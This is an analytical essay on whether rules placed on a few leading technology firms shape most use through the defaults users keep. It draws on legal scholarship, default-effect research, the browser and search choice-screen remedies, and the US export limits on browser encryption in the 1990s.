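# Rules on Leading Technology Firms and the Defaults Most Users Get

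## The argument that rules on leading firms work through defaults

A government that wants to change how people use a technology can put duties on the users or on the companies that make the product. Companies are easier to regulate because there are fewer of them to inspect. A country may have tens of millions of telephone users but only a handful of telephone companies. However, a rule on companies binds only those companies, so a user who dislikes the result can look for a switch that turns it off, alter the product, or go to a maker the rule doesn't cover.

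Defenders of these rules argue that most people never change the default, meaning whatever a user gets without choosing or changing anything. A rule on the firms that supply most people will therefore alter most use of the technology, even though a determined minority evades it. Critics usually have that minority in mind. Lawyers developed this argument when the internet seemed to let anyone evade the law. It also applies to artificial intelligence, where a rule may bind a few large developers while others publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and change.

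Some terms need fixed meanings. A leading firm is a company whose product reaches most users, or is the most capable, at the time lawmakers write the rule. A firm is bound if the rule covers it and unbound if, in law or in practice, it does not. A bypass is any step by which a user escapes the default, and the bypass rate is the share of users, or of uses, that escape. Spelled out, the argument then has four premises:

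1. Most people use the products of a few leading firms.
2. Most of those people keep the default.
3. A rule can make the leading firms change the default so that each use does less harm.
4. The people who keep the default would otherwise do most of the harm.

The conclusion is that the rule averts most of the harm, even when people can bypass it. Those who make the argument tend to stop at the third premise, which is enough to show that the rule changes most of what people use. But a rule can do that and still leave most of the harm in place, so the conclusion also needs the fourth premise.

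### The lawyers who made it

The best-known version of this argument is in Lawrence Lessig's *Code version 2.0* (2006), a revision of his 1999 book. Lessig, an American law professor, wrote the original against the belief, then common among internet enthusiasts, that governments could not control life online. He argued that software constrains people much as a locked door does, and that a government can steer the public by regulating whoever writes the software. When Congress wanted telephone networks that made police work easier, it acted through the telephone companies, which were few, easy to check and unwilling to risk the penalties for disobeying. Lessig argued that governments gained the same power over the internet as companies took over writing its software from volunteers and universities. His chief example was the American limit on exporting encryption, which skilled programmers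 ignored but firms such as Netscape and IBM obeyed.

Lessig granted that people would always find ways round a control, but denied that this mattered much. "Tiny controls, consistently enforced, are enough to direct very large animals," he wrote, referring to cows and wire fences. He was discussing digital identification. A government could give people reasons to carry an online ID without ordering them to, for example by requiring gambling sites to check age and residence, or by making card companies bear the cost of fraud on purchases made without an ID. Past some tipping point, carrying an ID would become normal, and anyone who refused would have access to much less of the internet. Lessig's test was whether the government could shift the network towards traceability "as a default", and he thought it obviously could.

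Lessig offered a mechanism and an analogy, but his forecast of a perfectly regulable internet had not come true by the time he was revising the book, as a friend with an inbox full of spam wrote to tell him. Lessig accepted part of the criticism, conceding that his theory did not explain what would push small controls past the tipping point. He took an answer from Jonathan Zittrain, another legal scholar, whose work on malicious software suggested to him that some online catastrophe would create the political will. He did not count how many people stay within such controls.

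Jack Goldsmith's *Against Cyberanarchy* made a similar argument before the revision, against writers he called "regulation skeptics". They held that anyone who disliked a country's law could send the same material from somewhere else. Goldsmith agreed, but pointed out that a state can still act on whatever is inside its borders. It can punish residents who obtain the forbidden material, make internet providers screen for it, or regulate the hardware and software through which it arrives. Each step makes the material harder or riskier to get. Goldsmith wrote that "regulation need not be perfect to be effective"; it only has to add enough difficulty or risk to bring the activity under acceptable control. He did not say how much is enough, and thought the answer depended on the regulator's values and on unresolved empirical questions.

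Goldsmith also retold a case that shows how far a rule on a single firm can travel. In December 1995 the Bavarian Justice Ministry threatened to prosecute CompuServe, an online service with offices and servers in Germany, for carrying discussion groups that broke German pornography law. CompuServe blocked the groups. The technology of the day did not let it block them for Germans alone, so its customers everywhere in the world lost them. (When Goldsmith himself writes of "default laws" he means something else, legal rules that the parties to a contract may replace with their own.)

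Lessig's users, like cattle, stay put because there is a fence and the grass is good enough, whereas Goldsmith's stay because leaving is not worth the trouble or expense to them. On Goldsmith's account, the people who most want what a rule forbids are the ones who will leave anyway. That matters little if they are few and harmless, but it is a serious problem if they are the reason for the rule.

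Derek Bambauer, a law professor, named the opposite mistake in his 2012 essay *The Myth of Perfection*. Observers of internet censorship in China and Iran often concluded that it could not work, because readers could get round it with proxy servers or with Tor, a program that disguises where a connection comes from. Bambauer replied that censorship works despite these gaps because few people use such tools. Most people run standard software and find special tools a nuisance to install and update, and using one may draw the attention of the police. A government, he argued, needs only to keep the material from most people.

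The example is strong, but it supports rules on leading firms less than it seems to. Bambauer cites only one magazine article, from 2010, for the claim that few people use circumvention tools. One reason he gives for this is fear of the state, which doesn't apply where a bypass is legal and the maker of a product the rules don't cover can advertise it openly. A national filter also covers every connection in the country, so nobody can escape it just by switching brands. Only the nuisance of getting around the default carries over to rules on leading firms. The example also satisfies the fourth premise almost by definition, since the harm a censor wants to prevent is ordinary people reading the news. A leaky filter would do little for a censor who needed to keep one document from a dozen dissidents.

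### Post's objection

In *What Larry Doesn't Get* (2000), David Post attacked the first premise. Post, a law professor with libertarian sympathies, was reviewing the first edition of Lessig's book, and he noticed how much of it rested on the idea that commerce puts the writing of software in the hands of a few large companies. Lessig had treated this as inevitable and, in Post's view, had hardly defended it. Post saw the opposite on the internet, where new sites and designs were appearing rapidly. He argued that if many designs compete, users can choose whether to obey the controls in any one of them. Bookshops, for example, let customers browse without any law requiring it, because customers like it and could go elsewhere.

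Whether a few firms lead a market has to be established case by case, and Lessig's own revised book contains examples that are awkward for his argument. By 2006, web servers running Linux, an operating system built by volunteers, were taking share from Microsoft, and Lessig expected file sharing to outlive every company that supported it. He had by then added an exception for open code to his theory. In 1996 the French government asked Netscape to weaken the security protocol in its browser so that French officials could read the traffic. Lessig wrote that if Netscape had agreed, anyone could have built a replacement for the weakened part, because the browser's code was open, and users would have preferred the replacement. Most people cannot rewrite even an open browser, he explained, but they are protected by a community of developers who are able and allowed to do it for them.

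Post's argument is weaker when he moves from whether alternatives exist to whether people use them, as an institution he admired shows. The managers of the Mail Abuse Prevention System kept a blacklist of internet providers that they thought were helping senders of junk mail. Other providers could subscribe to the list and delete all mail to or from the addresses on it. Rival anti-spam schemes existed, and no government took part. Yet in Post's own illustration, his employer, Temple University, might subscribe, and mail between him and a correspondent at a blacklisted provider would then be deleted. Despite the rival schemes, the university would have made the choice, and Post would have got the result as a default.

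So his objection adds a condition to the argument but does not refute it. A rule on the leading firms loses its effect when it actually causes people to move from suppliers it binds to suppliers it doesn't. This movement is called displacement here. The availability of many other suppliers is weak evidence that people will move to them.

### Why people keep defaults

Psychologists and economists have studied the second premise far more closely than the lawyers did. The standard experiment compares an opt-in version of a choice, where people must act to get an option, with an opt-out version, where they get it unless they act. The textbook case is organ donation. Countries that register people as donors unless they object have registration rates in the high nineties, far above the rates in countries that ask people to register.

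Researchers usually give three reasons why people keep a pre-selected option. Ease means that keeping the default takes no effort. Endorsement means that people read the default as a hint about what the designer thinks they should do. Endowment means that people see the default as the existing state of affairs and any change as a loss. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) sorted existing studies by these reasons and linked endorsement and endowment, but not ease, to larger effects. If that holds outside experiments, users should be more likely to keep a default they see as a sensible recommendation than one they see as an obstacle put there by a government, even when both take the same number of clicks to change.

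A meta-analysis pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. On average, opt-out defaults increased uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (d = 0.68) compared with opt-in defaults, and by about 27 percentage points in studies with a yes-or-no choice. Forty-six of the 58 results were positive, ten showed no significant effect and two were significantly negative. Nearly all of this variation came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices and smaller effects on environmental ones.

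A later dispute casts doubt on averages of this kind. Journals publish striking results more readily than dull ones, so an average of published studies tends to be too high. A meta-analysis in the journal PNAS pooled 447 effects of "nudges", small changes in how choices are presented, and put the average at d = 0.43, according to the research-methods blog Data Colada. Two replies in the same journal corrected for publication bias and found average effects close to zero. Szászi and colleagues put the average within 0.01 of zero, according to the blog post *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026). *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) averaged several statistical models of how the bias arises, giving more weight to those that predicted the data best, and got a corrected average of 0.04.

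This damages the case for defaults less than the titles suggest, because the pooled studies covered reminders, labels and much else as well as defaults. Maier and colleagues also split the results by type. For changes to the structure of a choice, the type that includes defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and they called the evidence undecided. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.23, and the data favoured a real effect by about three to one. For nudges that only supply information, they found strong evidence of no average effect. Data Colada objected that an average over such different things means little. Maier and colleagues agreed, in a reply on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, that the differences between studies are an important issue. Their letter had already allowed that some nudges may work even where the average effect is zero.

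Jachimowicz and colleagues had run their own check for missing studies and found the opposite, that the literature lacked, if anything, some large effects. They warned that such checks are unreliable when results vary as much as these do. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reported another null result after correction, in the field where defaults had already looked weakest. The evidence suggests that defaults often shift choices, but nobody can predict from the average how large the shift will be in a particular case.

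Decision time matters as well. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) combined four experiments, one of them on a nationally representative sample, with four pilots. The default had a clear advantage when people decided quickly, but a trivial one or none when they took longer. Someone determined enough to spend time, money or skill escaping a default almost by definition takes longer. Extending the result from seconds in an experiment to weeks of effort outside it is a large step, but it fits common sense.

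These experiments measure how much a default changes what people do, but the argument about leading firms also depends on how many people leave the default. Suppose that 40 people in a hundred would switch on a filter themselves, and that 67 keep it when it comes switched on. The default has changed what 27 people do, while 33 have left it. Neither number can substitute for the other. A tick-box on a form is also not much like a phone or a car, where leaving the default may mean breaking something or giving up a product that people like. For any particular rule, a direct count of who left the default is better evidence than the whole meta-analysis.

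### Ways of leaving, and who leaves

People can leave a default in three ways. They can switch it off if the maker provides a setting for that, and lawmakers can decide how hard the setting is to use or forbid it. They can tamper with the product in ways its maker didn't intend, but this takes skill and may void the warranty or break the product. Lessig doubted that many people would risk destroying a television to remove the V-chip, a filter that American law required manufacturers to install. People can also move to a product the rules don't cover, which takes no skill, but someone has to sell or publish one good enough to be worth the trouble.

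They also differ in how they can be measured. A firm can count the customers who change a setting. Tampering is usually hidden, so estimates of it come from surveys, inspections or guesswork. Displacement affects market shares, but these also change for many other reasons.

The need for skill is a weaker barrier than it looks, because one skilled person can prepare a bypass that others can use without skill, such as a patched program, a box that plugs into a socket, or a set of working instructions. Once that bypass exists, the difficulty of the original break hardly matters. The "darknet" paper, written by Microsoft engineers, made this point about copied music and films. Other people still have to hear about the bypass, trust it and bother to use it. Bambauer's remark that most people lack technical sophistication therefore applies best before such a bypass exists, and afterwards only his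 point about nuisance applies.

Who leaves a default matters as much as how many people leave it. Some harms are spread thinly across many ordinary users, as when a whole workforce saves too little for retirement because nobody filled in the form. Others, such as junk mail, are caused mostly by a few determined actors. Lessig reports a 2003 test in which spammers found an unprotected mail server within ten hours and used it to send more than 3.3 million messages within 66 hours. A default limit on how much mail people could send would have prevented almost none of that spam, even if every ordinary user had kept it.

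The spammers in this example needed a server that somebody else had left open. If such servers had come closed by default, the rule would have worked on their owners, who had no wish to bypass it. So a default can still limit a harm that a few people cause if they depend on products that many other people use.

### How much harm a default averts

Both considerations fit into one small formula. Let *k* be the cut in harm per use under the default, so that *k* = 0.9 means each use does 90% less harm than before. Let *w* be the share of the original harm done by people who stay on the default. Then

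share of harm averted = *k* × *w*.

If the people who stay did an amount of harm S before the rule and the people who leave did L, the total was S + L. Under the rule the total is (1 − *k*)S + L, so harm falls by *k*S. Dividing that by the original total gives *k* × S/(S + L), which is *k* × *w*.

Suppose 95% of users keep a strong default with *k* = 0.9. If the 5% who leave do 5% of the harm, *w* is 0.95 and the rule averts 85.5% of the harm. If they do 90% of the harm, *w* is 0.10 and the rule averts 9%. The product, the rule and the bypass rate are the same in both cases, but in the second each leaver does, on average, 171 times as much harm as each person who stays. That ratio may be ordinary for fraud or theft, since most people commit neither.

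| Harm per leaver, relative to each person who stays | *w* | Share of harm averted |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 95% | 85.5% |
| 3 times | 86% | 77.7% |
| 19 times | 50% | 45% |
| 171 times | 10% | 9% |

*All rows assume that 95% of users stay and that k = 0.9.*

Since *k* cannot exceed 1, a default can avert at most a share *w* of the harm. When the leavers do 90% of the harm, a flawless default averts 10% and a mediocre one perhaps 5%, so effort spent on perfecting it is mostly wasted. When they do 5%, raising *k* from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the share of harm averted from 47.5% to 85.5%. The bypass rate, which both sides of these debates like to quote, settles very little on its own.

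The formula tends to overstate a rule's effect in two ways. It assumes that users who leave do as much harm afterwards as before, but the unbound product they move to may be worse than the one they gave up. It also compares the default with a world in which nobody had the protection. If 40% of users would have switched it on anyway, only the protection of the other 60% is due to the rule. If the people who leave are those whose harmful uses the default blocks, *w* will be well below the share of users who stay, and using that share in place of *w* will overstate the rule's effect.

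### What "lasting" would mean

Defenders of a rule sometimes claim that its effects will last, which can mean that firms will keep the default after the rule is repealed or expires. Firms might do so because changing back costs money, or because users have come to see the new setting as normal, an example of the endowment effect. Lessig's tipping point would have the same result. But firms might drop the default if it was reducing their sales. Finding out which happens requires examining products after a rule has ended.

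The default may also stay in force while unbound firms come to offer what only the leaders could offer when lawmakers wrote the rule. The lag is the time between a capability appearing in a leading product and in a follower's product. During the lag, users who leave the leaders have to accept something worse, but afterwards they may not have to. Suppose a default has *k* = 0.9 and the users who leave do no more harm than anyone else. If the share who have left rises from 5% during the lag to 30% once rivals have caught up, the share of harm averted falls from 85.5% to 63%, even though the rule has not changed. It falls much further if the late leavers include the people who do most of the damage.

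## Browser and search choice screens

Since 2009, competition authorities have tried to weaken the hold of Microsoft's and Google's defaults. The results are better evidence than tick-box experiments of how firmly people keep the defaults of products they use every day. The authorities wanted people to move away from a leading firm, whereas a rule that works through a leader's product needs people to stay. A remedy that barely reduces a leader's share therefore supports the second premise, that most people keep the default.

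People may stay with the default for different reasons. Some never think about it and would probably put up with a slightly worse product. Others have considered it and prefer the leader's product, and they may leave if a rule spoils what they like about it. The two groups cannot be told apart from market shares alone.

### Microsoft's browser screen

In 2009 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, was investigating whether Microsoft had abused its position by tying its browser, Internet Explorer, to Windows. Microsoft ended the investigation that December by promising that until 2014 it would show European users a choice screen, a window from which they could install other browsers. The Commission made the promise legally binding. According to Internet News' *Microsoft Fined for Violating Browser Choice in Europe* (2013), Microsoft sent the screen through Windows Update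 to computers running Windows XP, Vista and 7, so it also reached people who had bought their machines years earlier. It appeared only if Internet Explorer was their default browser.

By November 2010 people had downloaded 84 million browsers through the screen, according to the European Commission's press release *Antitrust* (2013). The Commission called this a great success, but a download is weak evidence that someone switched browsers. The screen offered browsers for use alongside Internet Explorer or in place of it, one person could download several, and some people would have downloaded a rival browser without the screen.

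Microsoft then left the screen out of Windows 7 Service Pack 1, an updated edition of the system, from May 2011 to July 2012, so about 15 million people in the EU never saw it. The Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, roughly €37 for each of them, the first time it had fined a company for breaking a commitment of this kind. The omission accidentally created something close to an experiment, because comparing browser use on machines with and without the screen would have indicated how many people switched browsers because of it. The press release does not include this comparison or a figure for rivals' downloads during the gap.

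The episode is more informative about enforcement. The Commission had only one company and one screen to inspect, and anybody could have looked for the screen on a new computer, yet the Commission documented the failure only after 14 months.

### Android in the EEA, Russia and Turkey

The evidence on phones is much better. Google licenses Android, its mobile operating system, to phone makers. In 2017 and 2018, authorities in Russia, the EU and Turkey each penalised it for using those licences to make its own search engine the default. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) compared the three remedies that followed.

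In the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus three neighbours, Google put a choice screen on new Android phones and tablets sold from March 2020. The search engine the buyer picked then handled searches from the home screen and in Chrome, Google's browser. At first the screen listed Google and three rivals, which won their places in an auction by bidding what they would pay Google for each user who chose them. Rivals complained, and in September 2021 Google made the places free, listed up to twelve engines and put the five most popular in each country at the top.

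In Russia, Google had to show a choice screen both to buyers of new Android phones and to existing owners, who received it through an update in April 2017. The options were always Google, Mail.ru and Yandex, a Russian search engine that already had about 30% of mobile searches. The Russian authority's remedy also required Google to let phone makers pre-install rivals.

Turkey had no choice screen. Its competition authority ordered Google to remove the contract terms that made Google search the default, and forbade it to use payments to get the same result. Phone makers could then negotiate with any search company.

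The researchers estimated the effects by comparing the change in Google's share in each place with the change over the same months in countries without a remedy, which removes any trend common to both. An earlier version of the paper, Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2023), gives the average shares of mobile search for the 18 months before and after each remedy:

| Place | Google before | Google after | Change | Change in comparison countries | Difference |
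|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEA | 98.50% | 98.19% | −0.31 | −0.16 | −0.15 |
| Russia | 67.07% | 57.99% | −9.08 | +0.69 | −9.77 |
| Turkey | 96.82% | 86.54% | −10.28 | +0.41 | −10.69 |

*Changes and differences are in percentage points. The comparison countries are other European countries.*

The published article estimates the effect at less than 1 percentage point in the EEA and more than 10 in both Russia and Turkey. The 2023 version estimated just under 2 in the EEA, about 7 in Russia and about 12 in Turkey. The estimates evidently depend on the choice of comparison countries and period, but the effect is much smaller in the EEA than in Russia or Turkey under every choice.

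Part of the gap comes from how many people saw the screen. In the EEA, only buyers of new Android devices saw it, and most people keep a phone for several years. Using data on phone shipments, Decarolis and colleagues estimated that about 95% of people who saw the EEA screen chose Google, compared with about 98% who had used it before. If every Android user in the EEA had seen the screen, Google would have lost about 3 percentage points among them, still far less than it lost in Russia.

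The results also depended on which rivals were offered. Across the three remedies, an engine with one more percentage point of desktop search share in a country gained about 0.38 points more on mobile. Desktop share is a proxy for how well people knew an engine, because they choose more actively on computers. Stronger privacy protection brought no detectable gain. That fits the case of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that sells itself on privacy and won a place in every EU country in the first two auctions. Its chief executive said "nothing happened" after them, according to Search Engine Land's *Google’s search choice screen had virtually no effect on search market share*.

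The design of the screen seems to have mattered less. In the 2023 version of their article, Decarolis, Li and Paternollo predicted that Google's share would fall by nearly 3 points if the EEA screen always showed its strongest local rival. The free screen came close to testing this, and in the online appendix to the published article they found no matching fall. Showing people a rival more often had little effect when they hardly knew it.

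Google kept most of its users in Russia even after all Android users there were shown a choice screen that included Yandex, a strong and well-known domestic rival. According to the estimates in the 2023 version, Google lost between 12% and 20% of its previous share. Some of the people who stayed had iPhones, which the remedy did not cover.

Turkey is the exception. Google lost more than 10 percentage points of market share there, from a position almost as strong as the one it held in the EEA. The obvious explanation is that phone makers began choosing the default themselves. In May 2020 the head of Yandex's Turkish business announced a deal that made Yandex the default on Huawei phones there. From October 2018 phone makers in the EEA could also license Google's app store without taking its search app or browser, but Decarolis and colleagues saw no significant change in market shares afterwards.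 They suspect that Google's payments kept phone makers loyal, and Turkey had banned payments for that purpose.

However, some of the 10 points in Turkey probably came from Google's service getting worse and Yandex's getting better. Google's share began to fall soon after the authority's decision in September 2018, almost a year before Google first revised its contracts. Google also withdrew its shopping-comparison service from Turkey, and Yandex was expanding its other services there.

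### Paying people to leave Google

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tried to separate inattention from preference by paying people to use a search engine they hadn't chosen. They recruited American desktop users from an online survey panel in spring 2024 and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches for two months. The results cover the 1,461 people who kept the extension to the end, 96% of whom were Google users.

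The researchers randomly divided these Google users into groups. A control group received irrelevant instructions about bookmarks. Some people had to choose a default search engine and then got step-by-step help setting it. Others were offered $10 to make Bing, Microsoft's search engine, their default for two days, and got no prompt to change back afterward. The rest were offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, and then had to choose between Google and Bing without payment.

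| What the researchers did | Bing's share during the paid period | Bing's share near the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | – | about 1% |
| Asked people to choose | – | 2.5% |
| Paid for two days, then left them alone | 73% | 40% |
| Paid for two weeks, then asked them to choose | 60% | 22% |

*Average shares among people who had used Google, including those who refused the money. The last row leaves out people whose Bing results the researchers altered.*

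When researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, only 1.2% picked Bing. Most preferred Google, but many had never tried Bing. Of those who were paid $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 33% kept it when the payment ended and they had to choose. Among people who stayed with Bing after being paid to try it, 66% said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it.

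Among those who took the two-day offer, Bing still had 66% of searches after a week and 46% after two months. In the exit survey, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much trouble, while 38% said they wanted to keep Bing. To fit the results, Allcott and colleagues built a model in which changing the setting takes almost no effort but 34% of people never think about it. This agrees with the earlier finding that defaults have much less effect when people take time over a decision.

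Offering people $1 to use Bing for two weeks brought its share to 31%, but offering $25 raised it only to 74%. Many people hardly mind which search engine they use for that long, but a minority care a great deal.

These participants were younger and better educated than American adults in general, and they answer surveys for money, so they may respond more readily to a $10 offer. They had also just learned where the setting was, which should have made it easier to switch back. The study did not cover phones, where settings may be harder to change.

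### Prescribing a default or removing one

These results suggest that a rule prescribing a default should move most users, while a rule that only removes a default should move far fewer when people prefer the leader's brand. The evidence supports the claim about removal well, though the Russian case shows that a familiar rival makes a difference. Removing a default may even help the leader. When Allcott and colleagues asked Bing users to choose, Google's share among them rose from 3.8% to 18%, so a choice screen on every computer, including those that start with Bing, could leave Google with more users than before.

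The EU has nevertheless extended the approach through its Digital Markets Act, which requires choice screens for browsers and search engines. The Act's duties on the largest platforms took effect in March 2024. Allcott and colleagues used their model to simulate such a screen, shown to American desktop users when they first install Chrome. The simulated screen raised Bing's share by 1.3 percentage points.

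In the same model, making Bing the default on every browser raised its market share by 39 points, from 11% to about half, which is thirty times the effect of the choice screen. Roughly half of users would still end up with Google. The estimated cost to consumers is $73 per person per year, because many of those left on Bing would strongly prefer Google. If browsers started with Bing and showed the choice screen later, Google would lose 15 points and consumers would be no worse off on average, since they would know both engines before choosing.

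No authority in these cases ordered a rival default, so the claim about prescribing one rests on a model fitted to one experiment with paid volunteers. Turkey came closest, but its rule only allowed phone makers to choose a different search engine.

Microsoft's Edge browser comes with Windows and uses Bing by default. In the sample of Allcott and colleagues, about 73% of Edge users searched with Bing and about 99% of Chrome users searched with Google. Counting only the people who changed the search setting would suggest that both defaults held fairly well, but such a count leaves out people who have already given up the browser. Fewer than 5% of the sample used Edge. Some of the others had Macs, and the sample had a larger share of Google users than the population does, but many must have installed Chrome on a Windows computer and so avoided Microsoft's search default without changing the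 setting.

A safety rule on a leading firm is more like prescribing a default than removing one, because it changes what the leader's product does without asking users to choose. It also lets users keep the brand they prefer, which a Bing default would not. But the rule could make the product worse, and how much worse a product can get before people leave became an issue in the American case against Google.

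### The American case against Google

In August 2024 a federal court ruled that Google had unlawfully monopolised online search (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026, *Competition by Design*). The court found that Google was spending about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and Android devices. A company would be unlikely to pay that much for a setting that users freely change, although the payments also stop rivals from becoming the default.

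The court announced its remedies in September 2025. It let the payments continue but limited each agreement to one year, and it ordered Google to share some of its search data with "qualified competitors". The one-year limit lets rivals bid more often but does not help them outbid Google, which earns more from a default because more people use Google when it is the default than would use a rival in the same position. Britain's competition authority made this argument about an earlier set of deals, and Decarolis and colleagues drew on it to explain why rivals rarely win defaults.

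Sharing Google's data with rivals is supposed to improve their results. Using Bing's records, Allcott and colleagues estimated that access to Google's data would raise the share of Bing searches ending in a click from 23.5% to 24.8% and would hardly affect market shares. They call this the most speculative part of their work. If the estimate is roughly right, data sharing would leave the default unchanged and improve something users barely notice. Kandula and colleagues have designed an experiment that covers iPhones as well as computers. One group of iPhone users gets a choice screen without Google on it, and another has DuckDuckGo set as the default automatically. Their paper reports no results.

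The court also had evidence from Google's own tests, which suggested it could make its search engine significantly worse without losing much revenue. Allcott and colleagues ran a similar test on Bing. For half the Google users offered $10 to spend two weeks on Bing, the extension silently reversed the order of the ordinary results on each page, so that the best links came last. Clicks on the top result fell from about 24% of searches to about 8%, and people who saw the reversed results rated Bing's quality lower than the others did. Yet the reversal reduced Bing's share by only 3.4 points, with a standard error of 2.9, so the true effect could be zero or as much as 9 points.

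The two tests suggest that most people don't leave a leading product over a moderate loss of quality. This is encouraging for rules that make such a product a little worse for everyone, but less so for rules that block a particular use completely. When a search engine puts its results in the wrong order, people can still find the page they want a few lines further down. When a product refuses their request, they have a much stronger reason to look elsewhere, and neither test measured what people do in that case.

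## Weak export encryption in web browsers

In the 1990s, the United States limited the strength of the encryption its companies could send abroad, and Netscape and Microsoft, which made the leading browsers, obeyed. Hardly any user could see that this made the browsers worse, whereas the people whose Bing results Allcott and colleagues reversed could see that something had gone wrong. The encryption rule was Lessig's chief example of governing through firms. The government has since dropped the limit, so the case also bears on whether a default outlasts the rule behind it.

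Encryption scrambles a message with a secret number called a key. An eavesdropper can try every possible key until one works, so safety depends on there being too many to try. Each extra binary digit, or bit, doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 128-bit key has roughly 3 × 10²⁶ times as many. In the late 1990s a purpose-built machine could find a 40-bit key in 5.9 seconds on average, according to the mathematics magazine Plus. At that speed, finding a 56-bit key would take about four and a half days, and finding a 128-bit key would be infeasible.

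A browser and a website encrypt their traffic with a symmetric key, which both sides hold. To agree on this key without an eavesdropper learning it, they commonly used RSA, in which the website publishes a second, much longer key. Anyone who can factor a large number in that public key can recover the symmetric key. Factoring is far quicker than trying every possible key, so a 512-bit RSA key is weak while a 128-bit symmetric key is strong.

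### Two editions of one browser

Until 1996 American law classed encryption products as munitions. A company needed a licence to export them, and officials usually refused one if the symmetric key was longer than 40 bits, though they were more lenient with products for banks. The limit for RSA keys was 512 bits, according to *Attack of the week*, a cryptographer's blog post. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history that sides firmly with the rule's opponents, says the rule was meant to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad so that American agencies could keep reading foreign communications. Inside the United States anyone could sell or use encryption of any strength.

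Netscape therefore made two editions of its browser, one with 128-bit keys for the United States and Canada and one with 40-bit keys for everywhere else. Accounts of the period often claim that most people, even in the United States, ended up with the weak edition because the strong one was too much trouble to get. No usage figures support this. The usual evidence is a 1999 Netscape download page on which the strong edition took more steps to reach, but the page does not show how many people those steps deterred. Other documents from the time do make the claim plausible.

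Many companies never made a strong edition. Developing two versions of a product cost money, so some sold the exportable one everywhere, and their American customers got weak encryption even though no law required it. The Clinton administration wanted something like this to happen. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes it as using the export rules to try to influence what Americans could buy, since it had no power over domestic sales. In *1996 Congressional Hearings*, Netscape's chief executive, Jim Barksdale (1996), told senators the FBI had admitted that export controls "may well have slowed the speed, proliferation, and volume" of encryption sold in the United States.

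Netscape made an edition with strong encryption, but for some time it would not let Americans download it. Weinstein, a Netscape employee, told a mailing list that the company's lawyers thought executives could go to jail for offering it online, even from a server that screened visitors. Americans had to buy it instead. One contributor to the discussion *Re: Netscape does the right thing* (1996) had found a licensed copy on a CD inside a $49 book. Linux users couldn't buy the strong edition at all, and Weinstein apologised to them. He wrote that getting the American edition to more people was one of his highest priorities.

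Netscape later allowed downloads. *Re: Fortify* (1998), another mailing-list message, quotes text from Netscape's site that year. Visitors from other countries could have the ordinary edition without filling out an "eligibility declaration", but versions with strong encryption always switched on were for citizens and permanent residents of the United States and Canada. Microsoft had a similar arrangement, and its site sometimes turned away eligible users. Microsoft's *Unable to Download 128-Bit Version of Internet Explorer* (1997) explains that the site might fail to recognise someone as American or Canadian because of how their internet provider had registered its address.

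A contributor to a later discussion remembered it differently. In a message that Leichter (2014) answered in *On 40-bit encryption*, he recalled that the links to Netscape's strong and weak editions were right next to each other. Both accounts could be true, since a form may have come up after someone clicked on the strong one, and the page probably changed over the years. If his memory is right, though, people who took the weak edition were put off the strong one by a form at most. Barksdale correctly assured the senators that American consumers could use strong encryption, but he didn't tell them how many did.

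### Getting strong encryption anyway

The export rule hardly hindered people who went looking for strong encryption. In 1991 the computer scientist Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting files and email. People had posted it only on American sites, but it soon reached foreign users, and the Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years. Kehl and colleagues report that in another case the State Department let an engineer export a book of encryption code but not a floppy disk containing the same code.

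Foreign companies saw a chance to sell stronger encryption. Barksdale told the senators about Sioux, a 128-bit product for web servers from Thawte, a small South African firm that used the American limits in its advertising and asked customers, "Why limit your security?" A later survey by George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used strong methods.

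Others sold or gave away programs that got around the encryption limits in the American browsers themselves. In November 1996 an Israeli firm announced a program that would give users of the international Netscape encryption as strong as North Americans had. Farber (1996) passed on the firm's press release to his mailing list in *Strong Encryption for International Versions of Netscape*. The 1998 message with Netscape's download text was about Fortify, which unlocked strong encryption in export copies. By then Netscape had built the strong code into every copy but made it work only with approved servers. Foreigners could also download the American edition, since the address checks were easy to get round, according to *Attack of the week*.

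The British consultancy Netcraft began surveying encrypted websites in 1996. InternetNews' *Netcraft Survey Analyzes Use of Encrypted Transactions* reports that, in the first published results, about one in three sites run by non-American companies could use 128-bit encryption. Netcraft concluded that the export rule had "done little to inconvenience" foreign businesses. That is fair for businesses that wanted strong encryption, but about two-thirds of the sites did not have it, even though it was on sale, and some of them would have been handling payments.

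Some of the two-thirds were obeying their own countries' laws, as in France, and others may have thought 40 bits was enough. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with Barksdale's claim that foreign customers "will not buy our exportable 40 bit product". Netscape's general counsel expected the company to lose at least $40 million of European sales that year, all of it outside the mass market, in security deals with banks, payment systems and company networks (*Prepared Testimony of Roberta R. Katz*, 1996). The German firm Brokat got its start largely because Netscape could not satisfy Deutsche Bank, and its business was adding stronger encryption to Netscape's weak product. Foreign firms therefore did take business from Netscape, but mainly among large customers that had something valuable to protect and staff who understood the difference between weak and strong encryption. Both Netscape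 witnesses were asking Congress to end the rule and had every reason to make the losses sound large.

### What happened when the rule ended

The government loosened its controls on encryption exports in stages. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's less strict rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the government relaxed the limit on 56-bit products in 1998, and in September 1999 it announced that companies could export keys of any length to most customers after a technical review. The new regulations followed in January 2000.

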